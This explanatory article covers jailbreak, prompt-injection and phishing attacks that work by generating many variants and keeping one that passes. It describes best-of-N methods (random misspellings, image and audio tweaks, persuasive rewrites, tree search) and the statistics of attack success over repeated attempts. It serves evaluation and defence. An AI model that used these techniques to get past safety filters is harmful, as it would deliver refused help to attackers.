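# Generating many attempts and keeping the one that passes: how cheap retries change attack and defence

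## What is an attack by generation and selection?

In an attack by generation and selection, the attacker gets something past a safeguard by producing many versions of it and using whichever one passes. The attacker does not need to understand the safeguard or know beforehand which version will work. Password guessing works the same way. Language models have made the method more widely usable, because they write and reword text so cheaply that an attacker can produce thousands of emails or questions to a chatbot.

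The safeguard in such an attack is a filter, meaning anything that decides whether an item passes. Spam classifiers, chatbots that refuse some requests, and people deciding whether to believe a message are all filters. The attacks that matter most here are jailbreaks, prompt injection and phishing. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, and prompt injection hides instructions in content the agent reads so that it acts against its user. The taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of prompt injection to the way the application joins untrusted text to its designer's trusted instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, defines phishing as a fraudulent request for sensitive data, made by email or on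 a website by someone posing as a legitimate business or reputable person.

### The parts of the attack

A generator produces candidates, the items the attacker hopes will pass. The filter blocks each one or lets it through. The attacker uses a test to learn how a candidate did, and a rule to decide which candidates to keep and when to stop.

One example is a person trying to get instructions that a chatbot refuses to give. The generator is a program that rewords the request in many ways, and the filter is the chatbot's trained tendency to refuse. The test is whether a reply contains the instructions, and the rule is to stop at the first reply that does. Another example is a phishing email that imitates an invoice. A language model writes the versions, and each version must pass two filters, first the mail provider's spam classifier and then the reader. The test can be whether the reader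 clicks the link, and the rule might be to keep the version that gets the most clicks and send it to the rest of the list.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on chatbots by generation and selection. Best-of-N means drawing N candidates and keeping the best one, or the first that succeeds. The generator made random surface changes to 159 harmful requests and used no theory of why the model refuses. A second language model graded the replies, and the program stopped at the first harmful reply or after 10,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when the researchers asked once in plain words, and to 78% when they allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request.

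The two running examples differ in what the attacker keeps. Someone who wants an answer from a chatbot keeps the answer, so one lucky reply is enough. A phisher keeps the email and has to use it again on other people. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful candidates again, they got a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. That would make a template unreliable for reuse, but it doesn't matter to someone who already has the reply.

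The test can also approve bad attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, 100 times each without changing a word. The replies varied only because the model picks its words partly at random. A crude test that only looked for refusal phrases found at least one success on every request. A stricter test, in which another language model scored how specific and convincing the replies were, found at least one on half of them. With a single reply per request, neither test found any. Repetition did produce real successes, but an attacker relying on the crude test would also have collected many useless replies, since some were incoherent or off the subject. The more candidates an imperfect test screens, the more chances it has to approve a bad one. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues read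 every flagged reply themselves.

No part of the attack has to be sophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues describe an investigation of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, investigators found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring images, rather than mathematical optimisation.

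### Where the attacker tests

An attacker can test candidates on the real filter, test them privately on a copy, or send them all without testing. This choice largely determines what the defender sees and when.

Testing against the real filter gives the most reliable results. The feedback may be a numerical score, a yes or no, a click, or nothing at all. But the defender's system receives every failed attempt and can keep a record tied to an account or an address. With the chatbot, an attacker can hardly avoid this without a similar model to practise on, because asking the question is both the test and the attack. Volume alone can attract attention. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. Willison reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that about 6,000 attempts all failed, and that the volume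 of incoming email triggered the suspension of a Google account.

Testing on a private copy of the defence hides the attacker's failures, because the defender sees only candidates that have already passed something similar. Criminals have bought this kind of testing as a service. In May 2025 police in several countries took down AVCheck, which let customers check whether various antivirus tools would detect their malicious software (CyberScoop, *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown*, 2025). The Dutch police called it one of the largest services of its kind. The same method works on email filters, and Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who trained an imitation of a commercial filter and used what they learned from it to get past the original.

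An attacker who tests privately on a copy of the filter can still be exposed through whoever sells or hosts it. Before the seizure announced in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, 2025), investigators made undercover purchases from the sites. Attacks practised on a copy may also fail against the real filter if the copy is easier to beat. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people tried prompt injections on 13 leading models, then reran a selection of the successful attacks on all the models. Of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a model that anyone can download and run in private, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had beaten Opus worked on the other models between 44%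 and 81% of the time.

The last option is to send every candidate to real targets and see what works. Proofpoint, an email security company, reported in May 2025 on a phishing kit that had been used to target Japan with millions of messages. An attacker who works this way needs no copy of the defence, gives no warning before the attack begins, and gets feedback from the victims themselves. But the victims also see the failures. A clumsy email can put its recipient on guard against the next one, and anyone who reports it gives the defender a sample. A careful phisher can combine methods by checking drafts against a copy of the spam filter, then sending the ones that pass to real people to see which work.

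### The arithmetic of retries

Defenders usually describe a filter by the share of attempts it stops. Suppose a filter stops 99%. Each attempt then has a per-attempt success rate, written p, of 1%. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one gets through is what remains:

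1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 1%, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000. It first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt. The table shows the result for three filters, whose strengths are assumptions chosen to show the pattern.

| Share of attempts stopped | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
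| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a filter lets through a tenth as many attempts, an attacker needs only ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success. A filter would have to stop about 99.999% of attempts to keep the chance of a breach at 1% against an attacker who tries 1,000 times.

The usual score is misleading because it is an average over attempts, while an attacker who can retry gets to keep the best of many. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best record of the 13 models, and only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on it succeeded. Those successes were spread over 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, so a model that stopped 99.5% of attempts still failed in about a third of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 8.5% of attempts succeeded, failed in all 37. The competitors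 could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know that much.

Researchers therefore report a second number, success within N attempts, which is the share of targets where at least one of N attempts passes. Technical papers call it ASR@N, where ASR stands for "attack success rate". The two numbers can differ widely. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators typically give each request only one or a few attempts, which understates the risk from attackers who can run many in parallel.

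A success rate is hard to interpret without N, the number of attempts allowed per request. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on the same model. The first method led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 replies per request and the second could draw only one. It trailed by 50 points when both could draw up to five. The second comparison also changed how the first method searched, so the number of replies may not account for the whole reversal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on similarly mismatched comparisons.

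The formula depends on two assumptions that real attacks often break. The first is that attempts are independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, distinguishes near-duplicate attempts, independently drawn attempts and adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and notes that each produces a different curve. Near-duplicates tend to fail together, so a hundred of them may be no more likely to succeed than a handful of independent attempts. An adaptive attacker learns from failure and can do better than the formula predicts.

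The other assumption is that p is the same for every target. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and first published in January 2025, reports experiments that contradict this, though they weren't designed to test it. CAISI staff used prompt injection to try to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks, and succeeded 57% of the time on average. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The tasks differed too much in difficulty for the average to describe each one.

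The formula also doesn't guarantee that repeated attempts will eventually succeed. If p is zero, no number of attempts will help, and a very small p can look much the same. If each of the 6,000 emails to Irarrázaval's assistant had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability of all of them failing would be about 1 in 400. They did all fail, so either the chance was well below 1 in 1,000 or the senders kept trying variants of the same few ideas. We can't tell which from the number of failures alone.

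### The offence-defence balance

Whether cheap retries help attackers more than defenders is a question about the offence-defence balance. The term comes from military studies, where it refers to how much each side must invest to win (*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it more loosely, for the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. The military definition is more useful for attacks by generation and selection, because it lets us compare what an attacker must invest to succeed once with what a defender must invest to prevent that success.

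If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for one success. In a hypothetical case where an attempt costs one cent and the filter stops 99% of attempts, the attempts needed for one success cost about a dollar on average, plus whatever the attacker loses in banned accounts. A filter that stops 99.9% raises the cost of the attempts to about ten dollars.

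A better filter needs more computing and staff, and it also produces more false positives, which are legitimate items that the filter blocks. If a mail provider handles a million legitimate messages a day and a stricter setting wrongly blocks one more in every thousand, 1,000 more messages are lost each day, even when nobody attacks. Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid. Vassilev and colleagues reviewed the main defences for classifiers that have held up against deliberate evasion, and found that all of them trade accuracy for robustness.

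Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that any measure of the balance must include what an operation is worth as well as what it costs both sides. A cost of ten dollars per success would deter someone idly curious about a chatbot's limits, but not a phisher who expects to empty a bank account.

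## How fast does success grow with the number of attempts?

The formula in the last section describes a single target, such as one question that a chatbot refuses to answer. The chance that all N attempts on it fail is (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pN), which decays exponentially, so if 70 attempts halve the chance, the next 70 halve it again. Across a set of targets with different values of p, the share on which every attempt has failed can fall far more slowly.

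Suppose an attempt succeeds 9.5% of the time against half the targets and 0.1% of the time against the other half, for an average of 4.8%. If the rate were 4.8% for every target, fewer than 1% of targets would survive 100 attempts each. With the mixed rates, 100 attempts each break nearly all of the weak half but less than a tenth of the strong half, so about 45% of all targets survive. Almost all of the survivors are strong targets, so the 4.8% average no longer describes the chance that a further attempt succeeds.

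The same thing happens with any mixture of targets. The survival probability (1 − p)^N is convex in p, so its average over several values of p is never below its value at the average p. For a given average p, differences between targets can therefore only slow the attacker's progress through the set.

### Deriving the power law

How much slower depends on how p varies across targets. Feng and colleagues model this variation with the Beta distribution in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The Beta distribution is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density at p is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α+β). The parameter α controls the curve's shape near p = 0. When α is below 1, the density rises sharply as p approaches 0, which means that many targets are very hard to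 break.

The share of targets that survive N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N · p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β)

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The two powers of (1 − p) combine into (1 − p)^(β+N−1). What remains under the integral is another Beta curve, with β + N in place of β, so the integral equals B(α, β+N):

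1 − ASR@N = B(α, β+N) / B(α, β)

The constant B(a, b) equals Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a+b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. Substituting this and cancelling Γ(α) gives an exact result:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

Only the second bracket depends on N. If α is 1, it equals 1/(β+N), which is close to 1/N when N is large. For other values of α it is close to N^(−α), and so

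ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

This is a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor divides the number of surviving targets by a fixed factor. Each target's chance of surviving still decays exponentially, but it decays faster when p is higher, so the survivors after N attempts are roughly the targets with p below 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, their share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α).

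With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 10, the mean rate is 0.5/10.5, or 4.8%. The table compares how many targets remain with how many would remain if they all had that rate.

| Attempts per target | Survivors if every target has p = 4.8% | Survivors if p follows the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 61% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 30% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 9.8% |
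| 10,000 | practically none | 3.1% |

The constant Γ(10.5)/Γ(10) is about 3.12, so the approximate formula gives 31% at 100 attempts, close to the exact 30%. At 10 attempts it gives 99% instead of the exact 70%. Feng and colleagues correct for small budgets by replacing N with N + β + (α−1)/2, which gives 70%.

With α = 0.5, an attacker must quadruple the number of attempts per target to halve the number of unbroken targets. Breaking 95% of the targets takes about 3,900 attempts on each, and breaking 99% takes about 97,500. Each failure is also evidence that the target is hard. The first attempt on a randomly chosen target has a 4.8% chance of success, but after 100 failures on that target, the next attempt has about a 0.45% chance.

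This slowdown matters only to an attacker who needs a particular target. If 100 attempts all go to one target chosen at random, the chance of at least one success is 70%. If each goes to a different target chosen at random, it is 99%, because each attempt then has the average chance of success, even after earlier failures. A phisher who will take money from anyone on a list can spread attempts across targets, while someone who wants one specific answer from a chatbot has to keep trying the same one.

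### Predicting large budgets from small samples

Testing a model with thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so evaluators want to forecast the result from a small sample. They could try each target 100 times and use the observed success rate as p in the single-target formula, but any target with no successes would then get a p of zero, and the formula would predict that it can never be broken.

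Feng and colleagues instead fit α and β to the counts from all the targets together. They then multiply the measured share of survivors at a small budget n by (n/N)^α to predict the share at N. They tested this Beta method on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated graders. They measured the true success rates using 10,000 attempts per request. From samples of 100 attempts, the Beta method predicted success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one test, the attacker made random changes to spelling and capital letters against GPT-4.1-mini. The true success rate under one grader was 93%, while the obvious method predicted 77% and the Beta method 89%.

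The same experiments show why a ranking based on single attempts can mislead. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write text that jailbreaks other models. Against GPT-4.1-mini, its average success rate on the first attempt was about 27%, compared with 15% for random changes, according to the fitted distributions. Random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and by 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted α was 0.37 for random changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, which succeeded easily on some requests and rarely on the rest.

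Across all twelve combinations of attack, model and grader, α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. At the lowest value, an attacker needs about 100 times as many attempts to halve the number of survivors, and at the highest, fewer than twice as many. Even for the same model, α changes with the attack, the set of requests and the grader, so a forecast made for one combination is little help in predicting results for another.

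An evaluator with a fixed number of attempts usually gets a better estimate of the exponent α by spreading them over many requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the steadiest estimate from about 1,000 requests with ten attempts each. The exponent depends on how many requests are hard, and an evaluator can't learn that from a handful of requests, however often they try each one. The software package SABER implements the method and also estimates how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate.

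The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption that real targets are not guaranteed to follow. It passed statistical tests of fit in nine of the twelve combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. In the two failures, too many requests broke almost always or almost never for the distribution to fit. The forecasts also tended to underestimate the attacker's success.

### The dispute over the curve

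Hughes and colleagues found the power law by plotting their data but did not explain it. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained it. Using the same data on 159 HarmBench requests, they confirmed that the failure rate for each individual request falls exponentially with the number of attempts, N. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate across requests follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. The Beta distribution satisfies this with b = α, as do many other distributions. For large N, only the hardest targets determine the shape of the curve.

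Their result also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attack broke every request within the budget, so the data had no tail of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the rise.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes how the share of surviving targets falls with the number of attempts, N. They compared plain harmful requests with the same requests plus text optimised by computer to weaken refusals. For plain requests, the surviving share fell as a power law, N^(−ν). With the added text, it fell as N^(−ν)·e^(−μN), where the exponential factor dominates once N is large. The constant μ is above zero only if even the safest targets have some minimum chance of failing. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed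 clearly from the power law, while a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it. If that pattern holds generally, repeated attempts with a strong attack would quickly eliminate most of a weak model's surviving targets, while a strong model's would dwindle slowly.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the power law and this reading of the crossover. In Biroli's model, p is approximately log-normal across targets, meaning its logarithm approximately follows a bell curve. Near zero, this distribution thins out faster than any power of p, so the exponent has no fixed value and rises slowly as N grows.

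Biroli's measurements support this drift in the exponent. Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were tested with the largest number of attempts, 10,000 per request. On the 7B model, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. With an exponent of 0.33, about half of the surviving requests remain after ten times as many attempts, compared with about an eighth at 0.89. A power law fitted to small numbers of attempts would therefore make the model look safer at large numbers than it is. Feng and colleagues reported errors in the same direction.

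Biroli attributes the crossover to the size of the dataset. The average over 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponentials. Once attempts have succeeded on every request but the hardest, only one exponential remains, and the curve drops exponentially, as it does for any single request. The drop came later in larger random subsets of the requests, as this explanation predicts.

Part of the drop also came from grading mistakes. The curve for the 3B model broke away after roughly 100 attempts with a lenient grader, but had not done so by 10,000 with a stricter one. Biroli read 97 replies to the 20 hardest requests, sampled from those that only the lenient grader had flagged, and found that 2 were harmful.

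The two explanations of the crossover are hard to tell apart on a single dataset, because any finite set has a hardest target with some smallest p. If Biroli is right, adding harder requests should move the crossover to larger numbers of attempts, whereas if even the safest possible request has a minimum failure rate, the crossover should eventually stop moving. Biroli's evidence doesn't settle which explanation holds for Halder and colleagues' attack. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of a request, which an outsider using a chatbot can't do, and a smaller one made random changes to the text. None used optimised strings. The cause hardly matters to a defender with a fixed list of things to protect, because an attacker who can make enough attempts to break the hardest item can break the rest too.

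Fitted to 100 variants of each request, Biroli's model predicted the surviving share after 100 to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on average, while the Beta distribution was off by a factor of about 1.7 on the 3B model and 1.9 on the 7B. Biroli drew 300 replies to each variant, or 30,000 per request. The result is therefore evidence that a few variants can stand in for many, but it doesn't show that a tester can predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts from 100 replies.

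### Targets that never fall

All these curves approach complete success as N grows, because they assume that every target has some chance of failing. If p is exactly zero for some targets, the curve levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues give the version of their formula that allows for this. If u is the share of targets with p = 0, then

ASR@N ≈ (1 − u) · (1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α))

Suppose that 10% of targets are unbreakable (p = 0) and the rest follow the distribution in the worked example. Success within 10,000 attempts is then 87% instead of 97%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 90%. A target can have a p of zero when a separate filter always blocks a certain output, or when a program restricts the model to a fixed set of possible answers. That zero applies only to a particular method of attack, so a request in another language may still break a target that no misspelling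 can.

It is hard to tell from data whether there is a floor, meaning a share of requests that never succeed however many attempts are made. When both graders had to agree that a reply was harmful, 39 of Biroli's 400 requests had no success in 10,000 attempts on the 3B model. After a million attempts, all 39 would still have none if p is zero for each of them, but only about four would if they are just hard and the number without a success falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.5. No success in 10,000 independent attempts shows only that p is probably below 0.03%, so Biroli treats p for these requests as unknown but below a limit, and doesn't assume they are safe.

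Grading errors can also hide the fact that some targets can't be broken by any number of attempts. If a grader wrongly counts 0.3% of harmless replies as successful attacks, an unbreakable target will appear to fall after about 330 attempts on average.

Allowing for a floor doesn't make a forecast reliable either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, fitted a Beta distribution with an extra share of targets with zero chance of success to results from 100 requests, each attempted 100 times, on models protected by a published defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the curve gave 55% success within 100 attempts, although the measured figure in the data used to fit it was 67%. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail rarely did, and a single Beta curve couldn't represent both groups. The researchers drew no conclusion about what happens beyond 100 attempts.

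### Attempts that don't count

N in these formulas is the number of attempts that could turn out differently. A deterministic filter always gives the same verdict on the same input, so sending it one message 10,000 times counts as a single attempt. The probability of success stays at p instead of rising to 1 − (1 − p)^10,000.

Repeating requests unchanged worked for Nguyen and colleagues because most chatbots aren't deterministic. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At zero, the model picks the most likely word each time, so a repeated request gets essentially the same reply.

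Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own experiment. One of their attacks used a fixed template, and they had set the model's temperature to zero, so the hundred attempts per request were one attempt repeated. Nothing looked wrong because every stored reply had come from the model. They raised the temperature, reran the whole experiment, and recommended dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts as a check. After the correction, this ratio was typically between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio is only a warning, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same standard refusal also produces one.

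Attempts can also fall between identical and independent. An attacker can write one version of a request and ask for many replies to it, or write many versions and ask for one reply to each. Biroli shows that, for the same total number of replies, many versions always do at least as well. The averaging argument applies here too, within a single target, because a version that happens to be weak stays weak however many replies the attacker draws. The difference is slight when each version has only a small chance of success, and it grows with the number of replies per version.

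### What a defender should want to change

A defender can try to lower the average success rate, make attempts less independent, or change how difficulty varies between targets. These options are easy to compare under the Beta distribution when β is well above 1, because the share of targets that survive N attempts is then roughly (β/N)^α.

Lowering the average success rate while α stays the same means raising β. In the worked example, raising β from 10 to 100 cuts the average from 4.8% to about 0.5%, and the share of targets that survive 10,000 attempts rises from 3% to 10%. As with a single target, an attacker can cancel this gain by making ten times as many attempts.

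Making attempts less independent lowers the effective N. If a filter treats trivial variants as the same message, so that 10,000 attempts amount to 1,000 different ones, survivors again rise from 3% to 10%, and they rise to 30% if the attempts amount to 100. This can be easier than making the filter more accurate, because the filter only has to detect that two messages are alike. A filter with random output has the opposite effect, because each copy gives the attacker another chance.

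The spread in difficulty between targets affects the exponent, and therefore how much each further attempt helps. If the average success rate per attempt stays at 4.8% but the targets are more unequal (α = 0.1, β = 2), 42% survive 10,000 attempts instead of 3%. Biroli finds a similar effect in the log-normal model. For a given typical difficulty, a wider spread makes a model weaker against small budgets and stronger against large ones, because a few targets are much too hard for the attacker.

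That protection leaves the easy targets more exposed, and attackers break them almost at once. It also doesn't help against an attacker who will accept any target, since only the average rate matters then. A chatbot developer gains from uneven protection only if the requests that are hardest to unlock are also the most dangerous.

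## How have language models fared against repeated attempts?

Hughes and colleagues released their best-of-N study in December 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their random changes to spelling and capital letters got past the safeguards on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% of requests to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, with a limit of 10,000 attempts per request for both models.

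### Random changes in 2024

Changing the requests mattered as well as repeating them. When Hughes and colleagues repeated requests without changing them, far fewer succeeded in the same number of attempts.

The same method worked on pictures and speech. For models that accept images, the researchers wrote the request inside a picture and varied features such as the text's font, colour and position. For models that accept speech, they varied features such as speed, pitch and background noise. With thousands of attempts per request, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests in pictures and to roughly 70% of the spoken ones. To adapt the attack to each kind of input, the attacker only had to find harmless-looking features to vary.

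Defences available at the time did not stop the attack by Hughes and colleagues. They found it similarly effective against circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful text. They also combined random changes with an opening text optimised to weaken refusals, which raised the success rate by up to 35%. The two methods complement each other because a good opening makes every candidate more likely to succeed and the random changes supply more candidates.

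### Disguises and rewriting in 2026

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested much newer models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Franco tried 7,826 harmful requests, first on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and some months later on Fable 5.1. Freely downloadable models with their refusals removed wrote rewordings of the requests, without help from a human expert. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful, because a single automated judge tends to overcount successes.

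The study compared four kinds of attack. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, alter every request in the same way, regardless of refusals. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once, without feedback, to make it sound legitimate. In iterative rewriting, it uses each refusal to revise the request. Tree search also uses the replies, but it develops several rewordings at once and drops the weak ones.

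| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Iterative rewriting covered only some types of request, and fewer for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, so that row is the least reliable.

The percentages in the table also have different denominators. Franco tried six disguises on every request and counted each message separately, so the 0.17% for Opus 4.8 is 80 successes out of 46,956 messages. Each tree search counts once per request, although it could send a couple of dozen messages. If all 80 successes fell on different requests, the six disguises together succeeded on about 1% of requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search. Tree search's success rate per request was therefore at least eight times that of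 the disguises, while the table's percentages suggest a factor of 50.

The low rate for fixed disguises doesn't show that the 2024 attack has stopped working, because Franco sent each disguised request only once and nobody in the study tried thousands of random variants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looked safe when each request was sent once. More recently, random variants also got GPT-4.1-mini to comply with most of the requests that Feng and colleagues sent. A per-attempt success rate of 0.17% would be reassuring only if attackers had to stop after a few attempts, or if nearly all the remaining requests had a chance of success close to zero.

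### Early successes and better candidates

When the adaptive attacks succeeded, they usually did so early. Against both Fable models, about half of the successful tree searches succeeded at the first of three steps, and the third step produced far fewer successes. Franco concludes that further steps help an attacker little.

That conclusion may be too strong. Attacks succeed on the easiest requests first, so returns would diminish even if feedback improved the candidates at every step. The search also ended after three steps, so it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with hundreds. The result does show that an attacker needs little patience to get most of the successes available from a short search.

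Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording succeeded on 7.6% of requests, close to the 8.8% for a short tree search. Random misspellings take almost no computing to produce, but each has a small chance of success. A language model can instead write a plausible professional reason for the request, which takes a little more computing but can be much more likely to succeed. Better generators therefore let an attacker reach the same result with fewer attempts, which leaves the defender less to notice.

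Persuasion worked on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5, so it appears much less effective against the newer model. Part of the difference may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacking model in the second round and did not rerun the first round with it. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but its size uncertain.

Fable 5 also did well partly because it often returned empty replies. Across persuasion and tree search, it replied to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Franco infers that Fable 5's apparent advantage under tree search is mostly a greater tendency not to answer.

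This comparison also has a weakness, because the models did not answer the same requests. If Fable 5 stayed silent mainly on the requests that were easiest to break, removing them makes it look worse than it is. An empty reply is as useless to an attacker as a written refusal. The difference matters more to a developer who wants the model to answer more often, because doing so may remove some of the protection. For persuasion, the gap still remained among answered attempts, with 0.7% succeeding on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

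The models also failed on different subjects. When Franco pooled the results for persuasion and tree search, 21.9% of attempts to get help with exploiting software flaws succeeded on Opus 4.8 and none did on either Fable model. For psychological manipulation, the rate on Fable 5.1 was 45.6%. An attacker with access to several models can treat each one as another attempt and take a refused request to the model that is weakest on that subject, so averages for individual models understate what such an attacker can get.

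Franco tested the models through a programming interface and did not reproduce all the monitoring and output filters of a finished product, which would lower these rates. Even so, the tests produced 1,315 confirmed harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four kinds of attack, so these totals don't rank the models.

### Prompt injection by number of attempts

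The data on retries is clearer for prompt injection, because some developers publish success rates for different numbers of attempts. These rates appear in system cards, the documents that developers release with a new model to describe how they tested it. An attempt succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden instruction.

In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would have been 38% and 99%. The measured rate was fairly close to that at ten attempts but far lower at 100.

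Results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, depended on what the agent was doing. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's February 2026 system card recorded no successful attacks in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

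The safeguards therefore prevented only about a quarter of the breaches a persistent attacker could achieve. The percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of the same kind used 14 scenarios. If Opus 4.6 faced 14 scenarios too, the difference is only three scenarios, so the estimate is rough.

Newer models do much better on published attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make a model take harmful and irreversible actions, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

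On this benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. A single attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

Anthropic later reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15, the lowest of any model tested on it at the time. The table compares the 15-attempt rates from both versions with those expected from the rounded single-attempt rates if attempts were independent and all scenarios equally difficult.

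| Model and version of the benchmark | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, first version | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, first version | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
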